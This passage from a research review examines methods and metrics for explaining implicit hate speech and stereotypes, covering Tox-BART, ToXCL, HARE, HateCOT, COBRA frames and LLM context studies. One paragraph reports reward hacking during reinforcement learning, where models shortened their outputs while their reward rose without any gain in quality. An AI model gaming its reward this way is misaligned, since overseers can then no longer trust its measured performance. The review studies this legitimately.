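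The ConceptNet half of the test is less convincing than the StereoKG half. For ConceptNet, the program drew even the random and least relevant facts from those it had found for words in the same post, so a random fact for a post on cars might still be about cars. This shows that the ranking is useless, but not that any text would work. For StereoKG, the program ranked the whole database by similarity to the post, so the least relevant facts should have had little to do with it, and on Latent Hatred they worked just as well.

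One reason is that even the top facts were poor. Two annotators rated how well these facts could explain the stereotype in 20 posts from each dataset. For StereoKG on SBIC, their average ratings on a five-point scale were 0.43 and 0.19. Ratings were highest for StereoKG on Latent Hatred, at 2.35 and 1.15, but relevance made no difference to BLEU there either.

So the nine-point gain on Latent Hatred can't come from the content of the facts. Perhaps the extra text acts as noise that makes it harder for BART to memorise its 5,722 training posts. Or perhaps this plain BART was badly trained, as Sridhar and Yang's score of 46.0 for the same kind of model suggests. Background knowledge may still be useful for explaining implied meaning, because a person who doesn't know what a coded phrase refers to can't explain it. But a keyword lookup rarely finds the right fact, because implicit posts tend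 to leave out the words one would need to look up.

Newer systems retrieve whole passages. *HateMirage* (2026) covers comments that spread hostility through false claims, and prompts models to write the target, intent and implication, with or without retrieved fact-checking documents. *PEACE 2.0* (2026) retrieves passages from an authoritative knowledge base and adds a summary of them to the prompt. Crescenzi and colleagues' raters preferred explanations written with retrieved passages, which is better evidence that retrieval helps than a BLEU score. Swapping in random passages would be an easy way to test whether the content of the passages made the difference.

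### Why GPT-3.5 had a BERTScore of 90

Yadav and colleagues also prompted GPT-3.5, without examples, to name the stereotype in each post briefly and in simple words. On SBIC the metrics disagree completely about whether it or Tox-BART is better:

| | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 37.5 | 15.4 | 90.1 |
| Tox-BART with toxicity scores | 64.9 | 63.8 | 64.5 |

Twenty volunteers with experience in language processing or computational social science then rated both systems' explanations of 17 SBIC posts. They sided with BLEU and ROUGE:

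| | GPT-3.5 | Tox-BART |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency (1–5) | 4.17 | 4.52 |
| Coherence (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.95 |
| Specificity (1–5) | 3.27 | 3.67 |
| Similarity to the reference (1–5) | 2.78 | 3.47 |
| Correct target group (0–1) | 0.49 | 0.78 |

Yadav and colleagues say that GPT-3.5 writes generic statements, which can earn credit from BERTScore because their words are close in meaning to those of the reference. For a joke that accuses Black people of shoplifting, it wrote "Racist stereotype about black people," which names the group and the kind of problem but not the stereotype. BERTScore still gives full credit for "black people" and substantial credit for "stereotype".

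This explains how an explanation with a ROUGE-L of 15 can have a BERTScore of 90, but not why Tox-BART averages only 64.5. Even two unrelated English sentences have a raw BERTScore of around 83, and on Latent Hatred, where every post has a reference, all the systems score between 82.7 and 92.9. An average of 64.5 is only possible if many posts scored zero or close to it.

Blank references are the likely cause. Yadav and colleagues' SBIC test set has 4,705 posts, but *ToXCL* (Hoang, Do and colleagues, 2024) reports only 1,924 toxic test posts with an explanation in the same corpus. That leaves about 59% of posts with nothing to match. If two blank texts count as a perfect match and a blank paired with text scores zero, a program that never writes anything would score about 59.

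Several of Yadav and colleagues' results are very close to this number. Their GPT-2 has a BERTScore of 59.0, and Tox-BART with all toxicity scores set to the maximum has 59.7. GPT-2's BLEU and ROUGE-L are both 62.72, as one would expect if nearly every post scored exactly 0 or 1. These models probably wrote nothing most of the time. Tox-BART's 64.5 would then be only five points better than writing nothing, and its good fluency ratings must come mostly from posts for which it did write something.

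Under the same rule, GPT-3.5 could not have scored above about 41 on SBIC if it wrote something for every post. It scored 90.1, practically the same as on Latent Hatred, so Yadav and colleagues seem to have scored it only on posts that have references, or to have handled its blanks differently. Their scoring code would show what they did. Either way, 90.1 and 64.5 are probably not comparable.

Latent Hatred gives a fairer comparison. GPT-3.5 has a BERTScore of 90.1 and Tox-BART 89.5, while their ROUGE-L scores are 10.4 and 26.3. Nobody has checked whether readers also prefer Tox-BART's explanations on this dataset. If they do, BERTScore's failure is that it gives the two systems nearly the same score. That is a serious weakness, but a smaller one than scoring the worse system 26 points higher.

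There are also reasons to be cautious about the human ratings. The authors vetted the 17 posts before the evaluation, though without looking at the models' outputs. Using twenty raters makes each post's average more reliable, but 17 posts are too few to represent thousands. The raters also saw the reference explanation and target group, and two of the five questions were directly about agreement with them. This gives a model trained on SBIC an advantage on those two questions. Its 0.40-point lead on specificity is better evidence that readers found its explanations more useful.

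### ToXCL separates detecting from explaining

Many earlier models wrote the label and the explanation as one text. Hoang and colleagues found that this harms detection. On Latent Hatred, Google's encoder-decoder model Flan-T5 reached 71.5% accuracy when it wrote both together, while RoBERTa, which only classified, reached 80.1%.

ToXCL divides up the work:

1. A T5 model, trained on *HateXplain*, names the likely target group, which goes into the input together with the post.
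2. A classifier on top of Flan-T5's encoder decides whether the post is toxic. In training, it also learns to imitate the probabilities of a larger RoBERTa classifier.
3. If the answer is yes, Flan-T5's decoder writes the explanation. If not, the system outputs a marker for "none".

Accuracy rose to 81.5%. ToXCL predicts the target group itself, so it also provides the test that Huang and colleagues left out. Adding predicted groups to the ordinary Flan-T5 raised its BLEU-4 (which counts sequences of up to four words) from 56.6 to 65.8 on Latent Hatred. But the predicted groups also raised detection accuracy, from 71.5% to 78.5%, and in this paper better detection automatically raises explanation scores.

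The reason is the scoring rule for "none", which gives 100 when model and reference both have it and 0 when only one does. This rewards silence very generously. The first row of this table follows from the share of harmless posts in each test set:

| | Latent Hatred: BLEU-4 | Latent Hatred: BERTScore | SBIC: BLEU-4 | SBIC: BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program that always answers "none" | 67.9 | 67.9 | 50.7 | 50.7 |
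| Flan-T5, label and explanation together | 56.6 | 69.8 | 46.0 | 85.1 |
| ToXCL | 68.1 | 77.4 | 49.0 | 86.1 |

By BLEU-4, ToXCL is as good as a program that never explains anything on Latent Hatred, and slightly worse on SBIC.

The rule is just as misleading for prompted models. Mistral-7B, which Hoang and colleagues prompted without examples, has a BERTScore of 27.1 on Latent Hatred. Only 32% of the posts there are toxic, so a model that explains every post can't score above 32, however good its explanations are. On SBIC, GPT-3.5 gets 48.7, far below the 90.1 in Yadav and colleagues' paper, which again suggests that the treatment of blanks matters more than the text. (Mistral's 79.9 in the same column is higher than the rule should allow for a model that almost never answers "none", so the SBIC scores of the prompted models may contain an error.)

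Hoang and colleagues also took 150 posts that needed an explanation from each dataset and had five native speakers rate the models' explanations. On a scale from 1 to 3, ToXCL averaged 2.56 for correctness and Flan-T5 averaged 2.35, with high agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81). These ratings are the best evidence that any of these additions improves explanations for readers. However, they don't separate the effect of adding the target group from the effects of the other changes, and the raters didn't see a prompted model's explanations.

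The raters also scored how toxic the explanations themselves were. Hoang and colleagues count a lower score as better, while Yadav and colleagues count a higher score as better because a moderator needs to see the stereotype spelled out. A vague explanation would therefore do well by Hoang and colleagues' criterion but poorly by Yadav and colleagues'.

### Training on a larger model's reasoning

HARE, a method from Yang and colleagues, uses GPT-3.5 to write the reasoning steps missing from SBIC's references, then trains smaller models on the result. In one version, GPT-3.5 gets only the post and an instruction to explain step by step whether it is offensive. In the other, it also gets the target group and implied statement that annotators wrote, and has to connect them to the post. If GPT-3.5 reaches the wrong label, HARE discards its reasoning and trains the smaller model on only the correct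 label for that post.

This improved detection modestly. Flan-T5-large classified 83.5% of SBIC posts correctly after training on the human annotations, and 85.2% and 84.9% after training on the two kinds of reasoning. The gain was larger on DynaHate, a dataset it had not trained on, where accuracy rose from 64.7% to 68.1% and 70.0%. Both models trained on reasoning also did better on SBIC than their teacher, GPT-3.5, which reached 80.1%, and 73.5% when it reasoned step by step. Filtering out the teacher's mistakes probably helped.

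Like GPT-2 on SBIC, the smaller models write the label before the reasoning, so any benefit comes from what they learned in training.

Yang and colleagues did no human evaluation either. They had GPT-4 grade explanations of 50 posts, and it preferred HARE's. The grading instructions mention depth and level of detail, and a short explanation like "women are less qualified" has little of either. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to favour longer text. They also found that HARE is more likely to flag harmless posts that contain sensitive words.

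*HateCOT* (Nghiem and Daumé, 2024) applied the same idea across datasets. It used GPT-3.5 to explain the labels of 52,137 examples from eight datasets, based on the annotators' notes and each dataset's own definition of the label. Because definitions of "hateful" or "offensive" vary, a model trained on these explanations has to learn to apply the definition in the prompt. Training on HateCOT improved the zero-shot F1 of Llama 2 13B by 10% to 119% on three other datasets.

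The ratio of harmless to harmful posts mattered more than the number of explanations per post. In a preliminary test, the average F1 was 64.3 with equal numbers of each and 50.3 with four times as many harmful posts as harmless ones. Using three explanations per post instead of one raised it only from 62.7 to 64.6.

Nghiem and Daumé also asked thirteen crowdworkers whether they preferred each model's explanations from before or after HateCOT training, using posts where both versions of the model chose the same label. The majority preferred the trained version for 44 of 50 posts with CoT-T5-XL, 31 of 50 with Llama 2 7B, and 28 of 50 with Llama 2 13B, so the training added less when a model was already better at explaining. The Llama 2 13B result is compatible with no preference.

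### Preference training and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning gives a model only examples of what to write, and preference training adds examples of what not to write. *SMARTER* (Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé, 2025) starts from models trained on HateCOT and has each model write one explanation for the correct label and others for the wrong labels, which serve as the rejected examples. For the hiring sentence, a rejected explanation might be that the sentence is a neutral remark about recruitment policy.

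Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the model on pairs of such texts. If *y*⁺ is the preferred text, *y*⁻ the rejected one, π the model in training and π₀ a frozen copy from before, the loss is

*L* = −log σ( β [ log(π(*y*⁺)/π₀(*y*⁺)) − log(π(*y*⁻)/π₀(*y*⁻)) ] ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how strongly the pairs pull the model away from its starting point. The loss falls as the preferred text becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. On *HateXplain*, F1 for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 58 to 64. A related method, KTO, which uses single texts marked good or bad instead of pairs, had no benefit there and lowered the scores on Latent Hatred.

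DPO here rewards explanations that support the right label, whether or not they are good explanations. The method depends on models generating a justification for any label they are given. Nghiem and colleagues report that over 96% of the final explanations agree with the predicted label, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, but a model that can justify any label would pass this check even when the label is wrong. The same worry applies to *PEACE 2.0*, which includes the predicted label in the prompt for the explanation.

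Reinforcement learning goes further, because the model learns from its own attempts. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method widely used for reasoning models, the model writes several answers to the same input. Each answer's reward *r*ᵢ becomes an advantage,

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable. Two recent applications deal with hateful memes, which combine an image and text.

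*ExPO-HM* (2025) first trains a model on moderation guidelines and then uses GRPO. Its reward includes a proxy for reasoning quality, which rises when the reasoning leads to a confident correct answer and falls when it leads to a confident wrong one. The method leaves out human-written explanations because they made the results worse when used in the first stage. Even good human explanations can be hard for a model to learn from, since they differ from what it would write by itself.

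Rewarding a model for correct labels doesn't guarantee better explanations. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) reports that the models' outputs quickly became shorter while the reward kept rising. This is a case of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better. Training on written reasoning beforehand reduced the problem, and BERTScore was 0.741 with this training and 0.711 without it. A separate reward for the reasoning stabilised training but left BERTScore almost unchanged, at 0.740.

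### Do fine-tuned models still beat prompted ones?

For choosing labels, they did in Nghiem and colleagues' comparison. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over the labels in each task:

| | *HateXplain* | Latent Hatred, 3 labels | Latent Hatred, 6 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with DPO | 64 | 69 | 60 |
| GPT-4.1, zero-shot | 55 | 60 | 57 |
| GPT-4.1, 16-shot | 52 | 63 | 38 |
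| GPT-5-chat, zero-shot | 56 | 51 | 58 |
| GPT-5-chat, 16-shot | 62 | 60 | 40 |

Llama had 256 training examples per label and is far smaller than the OpenAI models. Its lead over the best prompted result is six points on the three-label task but only two points on the other two tasks. GPT-5-chat dates from 2025, and later models could easily have closed a two-point gap. Some of the lead may also come from learning the annotators' habits, which helps on these test sets even where the annotators were wrong.

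It is much less certain whether readers prefer the fine-tuned models' explanations. Nghiem and colleagues' crowdworkers compared only the paper's own two models, Llama and CoT-T5-XL. They preferred Llama's explanations for 73 of 98 harmless posts, but had no clear preference for offensive or hateful ones. In two older studies, people compared fine-tuned with prompted models. Yadav and colleagues' raters saw only 17 posts, and the prompted model, GPT-3.5, is now several generations old. Nghiem and Daumé compared prompted open models with the same models after HateCOT training, and the preference for the trained versions fell from 44 to 28 out of 50 as the base model improved. This suggests that a current model would gain less from fine-tuning.

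## COBRA frames: explaining a statement in its context

A white man who tells a non-white colleague "your English is very good" may mean it kindly, but the colleague may hear an assumption that people who aren't white grew up speaking another language. A teacher who says the same thing to a student is just giving feedback. A model given only the sentence has to explain both remarks in the same way, so it will be wrong about at least one of them. All models that explain single posts have this problem. MixGEN and Tox-BART attach facts or labels to a post, but they have no information about who is speaking to whom.

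*COBRA Frames* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset of statements in described settings, with explanations that depend on the setting, and a model called CHARM, trained to write such explanations. COBRA stands for "contextual bias frames".

### Three facts about the setting and seven explanations

A COBRA frame describes the context of a statement with three short pieces of free text:

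- the situation, in two to eight words, such as "debate about defunding police";
- the identity of the speaker, which can be a social role ("a teacher") or a demographic description ("queer man");
- the identity of the listener, in the same form.

The explanation has seven parts, all free text, whereas Sap and colleagues' earlier frame used fixed labels for five of its seven variables. The table shows two completed frames for the remark about English. The settings and the implied statement on the left follow Zhou and colleagues' examples, and the rest is an illustration, not data from the corpus.

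| | Colleagues | Teacher and student |
|---|---|---|
| **Situation** | two co-workers meeting at work | English class after an oral exam |
| **Speaker** | white man | English teacher |
| **Listener** | non-white colleague | student |
| **Intent** | to give a compliment | to praise the student's progress |
| **Target group** | non-white people | none |
| **Power dynamics** | racial difference between speaker and listener | the teacher grades the student |
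| **Implied statement** | non-white people are not native English speakers | none |
| **Emotional reaction** | embarrassed, feels like an outsider | proud, relieved |
| **Cognitive reaction** | concludes that colleagues see them as foreign, and avoids small talk | decides to take the next course |
| **Offensiveness** | microaggression | harmless |

Both speakers want to say something nice, so intent barely separates the two cases. The amount of power each speaker has doesn't separate them either, since the teacher, who can fail the student, arguably has more power over the listener than the man has over his colleague. The kind of power matters, as does whether the remark draws on it. Zhou and colleagues therefore describe power along a particular axis, such as race or gender, and note that the same person can be privileged on one axis and not on another. Gay men, for example, tend to have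 more privilege based on gender and less based on sexuality.

The emotional reaction is what the listener or the target group may feel in the short term. The cognitive reaction covers the lessons they may draw, what they may do next, and the long-term effects of hearing such statements repeatedly. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a student who starts to avoid a particular teacher. Their definition includes only negative effects, so a strict annotator would write "none" for both reactions in the right-hand column.

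The model predicts a person's reaction with almost no information about that person. The frame doesn't record whether the colleague was born in Ohio or moved there last year, and the colleague would probably react differently to the remark in each case. A later proposal is to explain what a statement conveys instead of its intent and effects.

Zhou and colleagues also wrote a frame by hand for a version of the hiring sentence, in which a man says to co-workers that "we shouldn't lower our standards just to hire more women". The implied statement is much the same as in Sap and colleagues' frame, but the speaker's intent differs. Sap and colleagues' frame labels the sentence "probably meant to offend". In the COBRA frame, the man wants to avoid hiring underqualified candidates and worries that gender quotas will lead to that. According to the frame, women may feel angry or less confident in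 their own qualifications, and may avoid jobs with men like him. Sap is an author of both papers, so even people who design these frames don't settle on one reading of the speaker's intent.

### A corpus written almost entirely by language models

No existing dataset paired statements with contexts, so Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write most of theirs. The statements come from ToxiGen, whose remarks about 13 groups GPT-3 had written. Starting from 13,000 statements that ToxiGen marks as offensive, they proceeded in two steps:

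1. GPT-3.5 wrote three likely contexts for each statement. Each prompt included five examples from a pool of fifty that Zhou and colleagues had written.
2. For each statement in each context, GPT-3.5 wrote all seven explanations, after seeing three complete frames from a pool of six.

This produced 32,582 frames for 11,648 different statements, at a cost of about one cent per frame. People wrote the examples for the prompts and checked samples of the output, but language models wrote everything else, including the statements.

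Three annotators checked 500 of the contexts. At least two of them found 92% of the contexts plausible, and 1% were complete nonsense. In a separate check of 567 explanations, at least two of three annotators rated 97% of the explanations as likely, and all three rated 84% as likely.

Zhou and colleagues report a kappa of 0.78 for the check of explanations, which looks unusually high for this field. They used free-marginal kappa, which assumes that two people guessing would agree half the time. With an observed agreement of 89.1%, that gives (0.891 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.78. But the two percentages above imply that annotators answered "likely" about 94% of the time. Two people answering at random in those proportions would agree on about 88% of the explanations, so Fleiss' kappa would be only about 0.1. The check is therefore good evidence that most explanations are acceptable, but annotators hardly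 agreed on which ones were bad.

"Likely" is also a fairly low standard. For an insult that a man shouts at a woman in an argument, GPT-3.5 predicted that she would feel "hurt, invalidated, angry, or ashamed". All three annotators accepted this, which is unsurprising because the list covers most of what she could feel. Zhou and colleagues observe that people tend to explain implications better than the model, which sometimes only repeats words from the statement.

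In one of the rejected cases, radical feminists say in an online forum that there are a lot of radical feminists in the USA. GPT-3.5 generated the implication that people who don't support radical feminism are wrong. None of the three annotators found that likely, and one suggested that the statement instead implies that the US has many supporters of radical feminism. The model's explanation attributed a prejudice to a remark that may not have expressed one.

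### How CHARM learns to write a frame

CHARM is a version of FLAN-T5 that Zhou and colleagues trained in five sizes, from 80 million to 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The input is an ordinary sentence that names the speaker, the listener and the situation, followed by the statement. The output is all seven explanations in a row, each between opening and closing tags that name the dimension, so a program can separate the explanations and score each one. Training uses the same cross-entropy loss as for GPT-2 on Social Bias Frames.

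About 31,000 frames served for training and 1,000 for testing, with no statement in both sets. These are the results for the largest model, together with the average length of the explanations in the corpus:

| Dimension | Average words | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 15.0 | 55.6 | 65.3 | 0.948 |
| Power dynamics | 10.5 | 54.0 | 69.9 | 0.937 |
| Implied statement | 19.7 | 36.7 | 44.7 | 0.918 |
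| Target group | 3.5 | 36.1 | 61.2 | 0.939 |
| Offensiveness | 2.1 | 29.8 | 47.5 | 0.895 |
| Emotional reaction | 16.8 | 23.2 | 32.6 | 0.898 |
| Cognitive reaction | 22.1 | 18.3 | 27.1 | 0.887 |

CHARM's BLEU scores don't reliably show which dimensions it handles better, because the references for some dimensions follow a formula and those for others don't. Its score for describing power dynamics (54.0) is about three times its score for predicting cognitive reactions (18.3).

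The prompts that GPT-3.5 imitated contain set phrases. In both complete frames that Zhou and colleagues print, the intent begins with "The speaker is trying to", and the power dynamics mention a "power differential between speaker and targeted group". Suppose CHARM writes an intent of 15 words, the average length, and gets only the five-word opening right. Then 5 of 15 words and 4 of 14 word pairs match, which gives a BLEU-2 of √(5/15 × 4/14) = 0.31. This score would exceed CHARM's average for both kinds of reaction, even though the explanation says nothing correct about the speaker's intent.

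Power dynamics can be even more misleading. Take this made-up pair:

- reference: "power differential between speaker and targeted group due to gender differential"
- model: "power differential between speaker and targeted group due to racial differential"

The explanation only had to identify the kind of power involved. The model's answer gets this wrong but still scores 0.85.

Cognitive reactions follow no such formula, and each statement has many reasonable ones. If the reference is "will feel less welcome and avoid those jobs" and the model writes "may stop applying for similar positions", the BLEU-2 score is 0, although both describe a woman making roughly the same decision. The metric also works poorly for offensiveness, because the references average two words and a one-word answer such as "sexism" contains no word pairs to match.

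Human ratings for each dimension would show how much of the gap is real. CHARM may well be worse at cognitive reactions, which require more guesswork than the other dimensions. But Zhou and colleagues report human acceptance only for whole sets of explanations, so it is unclear whether CHARM is three times worse or hardly worse.

Model size makes little difference to the scores. Going from 80 million to 11 billion parameters raises the average BLEU from 31.2 to 36.2 and the average BERTScore from 0.907 to 0.917. On power dynamics and offensiveness, the model with 780 million parameters scores higher than the largest one. This is roughly what one would expect if a small model can already learn the formulas.

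### A score for imitating GPT-3.5

GPT-3.5 generated both the training examples and the test references, so a high BLEU score partly reflects how closely CHARM's explanations match GPT-3.5's, even where GPT-3.5's are wrong.

The remark about radical feminists is an example. If CHARM repeated the explanation that all three annotators rejected, it would score 1.00. If it wrote the correction, "US has many radical feminism supporters", it would score 0.11, because the correction shares only two words and one word pair with the reference and is penalized for being short. Cases this clear are rare, since a majority of annotators accepted 97% of the explanations they saw. The more common loss is probably smaller and harder to notice. Where a person would have written a more precise explanation than GPT-3.5 did, a model that learns to write the more precise one scores lower.

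The whole COBRA corpus has the style of one model, whereas the references in Social Bias Frames come from many different people. This uniformity makes the COBRA references more predictable, which may be one reason why the scores for intent and power are so high.

### BLEU and people disagree about training with context

To find out what context contributes, Zhou and colleagues trained the version of CHARM with 3 billion parameters twice, once with the speaker, listener and situation in the input and once with only the statement. They also tested the model trained with context on statements without any. Human acceptance is the share of explanations that all three annotators judged likely, based on 100 test frames:

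| Context in training | Context in use | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Human acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 33.0 | 47.6 | 66.5% |
| yes | no | 31.0 | 45.0 | 70.8% |
| yes | yes | 35.7 | 49.5 | 75.5% |

All three measures agree that the model does best when it has context in both training and use. Compared with no context at all, BLEU rises by only 2.7 points, but annotators accept 9 percentage points more of the explanations. (GPT-3.5's own explanations reached 84% by the same standard, on a different sample.)

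A moderator looking at an anonymous post often doesn't know its context. When neither model was given the context, the one trained without it scored higher on BLEU and ROUGE-L, but annotators preferred the explanations of the one trained with it.

This may be because a model trained on statements alone learns the wording that fits best on average across the contexts GPT-3.5 invented, and such wording tends to overlap with the reference. A model trained on complete frames may still produce something more specific, suited to a particular speaker and listener, that readers find likely but that shares fewer words with the reference. This is only a guess, since Zhou and colleagues don't examine it.

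The reversal could also be partly chance. If the annotators judged all seven explanations in each of the 100 frames, or 700 per model, the 4.3-point difference would have a standard error of about 2.5 points. This estimate treats all the judgements as independent, which is optimistic for explanations from the same frame, but the comparison is a little more precise because all the models explained the same 100 frames. I consider the 9-point gain from full context fairly solid and the reversal suggestive. Even so, a reversal between two such similar models is a reason not to choose between models on a difference of two BLEU points.

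### Contexts that reverse the verdict

The likely contexts in the main corpus rarely turn an offensive statement into a harmless one. For a harder test, Zhou and colleagues collected 1,000 remarks from a website where people report microaggressions, and had GPT-3.5 write one harmless and one offensive context for each. It succeeded for 982 of them. For example, "Can you hear me?" is harmless from a caller on a bad phone line, but not from a male manager to a female subordinate in the same room.

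Annotators then rated each remark in both contexts. Zhou and colleagues kept the 172 remarks that all three annotators agreed were offensive in one context but not in the other, which gives 344 test cases. A program turned CHARM's free-text description of offensiveness into a yes or no by searching for phrases such as "harmless" and "not offensive".

| | Accuracy | Offensive cases recognised | Harmless cases recognised |
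|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "offensive" | 50.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.2% | 99.4% | 11.0% |
| CHARM, 3 billion, no context | 50.0% | 72.3% | 27.7% |
| CHARM, 3 billion | 66.5% | 98.8% | 34.2% |
| CHARM, 11 billion | 71.4% | 96.5% | 46.3% |

The last column isn't in the paper, but it follows from the other two because exactly half the cases are harmless.

The model without context receives the same input for both versions of a remark, so it has to give the same answer twice and is always right about one and wrong about the other. Even a perfect reader would score 50% without the context, so the model's 50.0% doesn't measure its quality.

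CHARM did better than GPT-3.5, even though it learned about these frames only from GPT-3.5. Nearly all of the difference was in the harmless cases, of which GPT-3.5 recognised only about one in nine. For example, when a professor tells a student in class "You're so articulate", GPT-3.5 explained that the remark implies people of colour are not usually articulate, though the context doesn't mention race.

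Zhou and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 picked up such readings from the examples in its prompt. The order of the frame's fields may also contribute. Offensiveness comes last in the printed examples, so the model has already written down a target group, a stereotype and a hurt reaction before it judges whether the statement is offensive. A model that has just explained how a remark hurts people is unlikely to call it harmless. Asking for the verdict first would test this, but the verdict then couldn't draw on the explanation.

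Even the largest CHARM model classified more than half of the harmless cases as offensive, so a moderator who used it on compliments between friends would soon start ignoring its output.

These results could also be inflated, because a model could do well by comparing the speaker's and listener's identities without using the remark itself. In nearly all the offensive contexts that Zhou and colleagues print, someone from a more privileged group addresses someone from a less privileged one, such as a white speaker and an Asian listener or a man and a woman. In the harmless contexts, the two people usually belong to the same group, or have only roles such as "parent" and "teenager". The setting gives further clues. Workplaces make up 27.5% of the contexts that annotators considered more offensive and 5.8% of those they considered less offensive, while for families the figures are 2.9% and 11.4%.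 Zhou and colleagues note that this fits earlier research showing that people accept rude language more readily from those they know well. But GPT-3.5 generated the contexts, so the pattern may partly reflect the settings it associates with offence.

Ruling out the shortcut would require contexts in which a white speaker says something harmless to a non-white listener. For example, the English teacher could be white and the student Korean.

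### Limits of the frames, and their use for counterspeech

Zhou and colleagues work from a US perspective and only in English. The 109 annotators who passed their qualification test lived in the US or Canada; 64 were liberal, 21 conservative and 24 neutral. The test also screened for people who understood the seven dimensions as Zhou and colleagues did, so the high agreement partly reflects this selection.

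The identities are often generic, such as "a white person" and "a Black woman". Explanations based on such broad labels may imply that everyone in a group reacts alike, which is itself a form of stereotyping. Zhou and colleagues raise this problem and suggest more specific descriptions. They also warn that data written by GPT-3.5 may leave out the speech of minorities, and they warn against using the system to suppress speech without human oversight.

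Other researchers have reused the dimensions to help models write counterspeech, or replies that argue against hateful posts. *Intent-conditioned and Non-toxic Counterspeech Generation using Multi-Task Instruction Tuning with RLAIF* (Hengle, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) trains FLAN-T5 on each of COBRA's seven explanations as a separate task, and then on writing replies. It then uses reinforcement learning to reward replies that oppose the post, argue well and avoid toxic language. The premise is that rebutting a post requires understanding what it implies.

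The evidence that this helps is modest. Without the explanation training, ROUGE-L fell from 0.221 to 0.216, and the share of replies in the requested style, such as a question or a factual correction, fell from 94.4% to 93.0%. The toxicity score rose more, from 0.067 to 0.124. But Hengle and colleagues list no adapter (the small set of extra weights they trained for counterspeech) for this version, so it may have differed in other ways.

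A cleaner comparison is between two versions of FLAN-T5 that were instructed to write a reply but not trained on counterspeech. The version trained on COBRA's explanations did slightly better, with a ROUGE-L of 0.169 instead of 0.157 and a toxicity score of 0.263 instead of 0.321. Hengle and colleagues' human raters compared the full system with ChatGPT and with a version without reinforcement learning, so their preferences don't show whether training on explanations improved the replies.

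### Do newer models use context better?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 test parts of the same problem with newer models, usually by asking for a label or a rating instead of a whole frame. More context doesn't reliably bring the models' answers closer to people's.

Suvarna and colleagues, who compared raters from inside and outside the target groups, also placed the ToxiGen posts in conversations. They had GPT-4o write a comment before and after each post, once to make a harmful exchange and once to make a benign one. Adding this context changed people's labels, mostly from harmless to toxic for posts about Muslims, Black people and women, and mostly from toxic to harmless for posts about the other groups.

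Models did worse on these posts. GPT-4o agreed with the target group's raters on 67.9% of the whole test set but only 64.2% of the posts with context, and OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini fell from 69.7% to 65.2%. These figures understate the drop, because the whole test set includes the posts with context. If it has the same mix as the full dataset, GPT-4o must have agreed with the raters on roughly 74% of the posts without context. Some of the posts with context may also be harder for people, so the ten-point gap may not be entirely due to the model's limitations.

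In close relationships, context can include years of shared history. When a mother says "You should spend more time at home with me", the remark might be controlling or sad, depending on that history. In *Words Like Knives*, Shen, Yerukola and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write arguments between friends, partners and relatives. Each argument had two backstories, one that makes a character look sympathetic and one that makes the same character look bad. People who read the unflattering backstory rated the character's remarks as more problematic, though the shift for single remarks was small (about a quarter of a standard deviation).

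GPT-4o, Llama 4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro all predicted these ratings better when they saw the whole conversation instead of a single remark. Adding a sympathetic backstory brought no significant improvement, and adding one that portrayed the character badly lowered Llama 4's F1 from 52.8 to 37.4. In Shen and colleagues' error analysis, Llama 4 and Gemini rated the remarks of badly portrayed characters as more problematic than people did, which suggests that they judged every remark by the character's reputation. This conflicts, at least for these two models, with their suggestion that the models may have treated the backstory as an excuse for harmful remarks.

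Shen and colleagues also asked whether a remark would make the listener feel better, worse or the same, which is close to COBRA's emotional reaction. The models usually predicted a more positive reaction than human raters did. Only Gemini, and only with bad backstories, predicted a more negative one. An explanation with an overly positive prediction would present a hurtful remark to a moderator as probably fine.

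Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, tested something very like the shortcut in the reversed contexts. They kept a joke the same and swapped the speaker and the listener, then asked five models, including GPT-4o and a version of Grok 4, whether the speaker was malicious (scored +1), benign (−1) or impossible to judge (0). If *V*(A→B) is the score when A tells the joke to B, the bias for a pair of identities is

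*B* = average over all jokes of [*V*(A→B) − *V*(B→A)].

A *B* of 0 means swapping the two people makes no difference on average. For jokes that mention no identity, the models labelled 46.2% as malicious when an able-bodied person told them to a disabled person and 21.4% when the roles were reversed, which gives a *B* of 0.50.

Differences like this might be defensible, since the listener's situation can affect how a joke comes across. It is much harder to defend what happened with jokes about a third group. When a white person told a Black person a joke about Chinese people, the models called the speaker malicious 73.1% of the time. With the roles reversed, they did so 44.3% of the time. On average, the bias was 1.7 to 4 times as large for jokes about an unrelated group as for jokes about no group. The models rarely chose the "uncertain" option, though they knew nothing about the two people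 beyond one word each. (People may lean the same way, and the comparison is between two versions of a joke, not between models and people.)

The listener's race matters in the remark about English because the implied statement is about race, but whether the speaker is white or Black has no comparable link to the content of the joke about Chinese people. A good explanation of power dynamics would have to connect the person's race to the content. The answer "racial power differential" doesn't do this, although it fits COBRA's references very well.

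Kim and colleagues also had the models play the listener and reply. GPT-4o's simulated subordinates took a boss's joke better than its simulated bosses took a subordinate's. When the speaker came from the more privileged group, GPT-4o rated how well its simulated listener accepted the joke at an average of 3.9 out of 5 for subordinates and 3.0 for bosses. These replies don't necessarily show that a boss's jokes hurt less. People laugh at their boss's jokes for other reasons, and what someone says in reply can be quite different from the emotional reaction that COBRA asks for.

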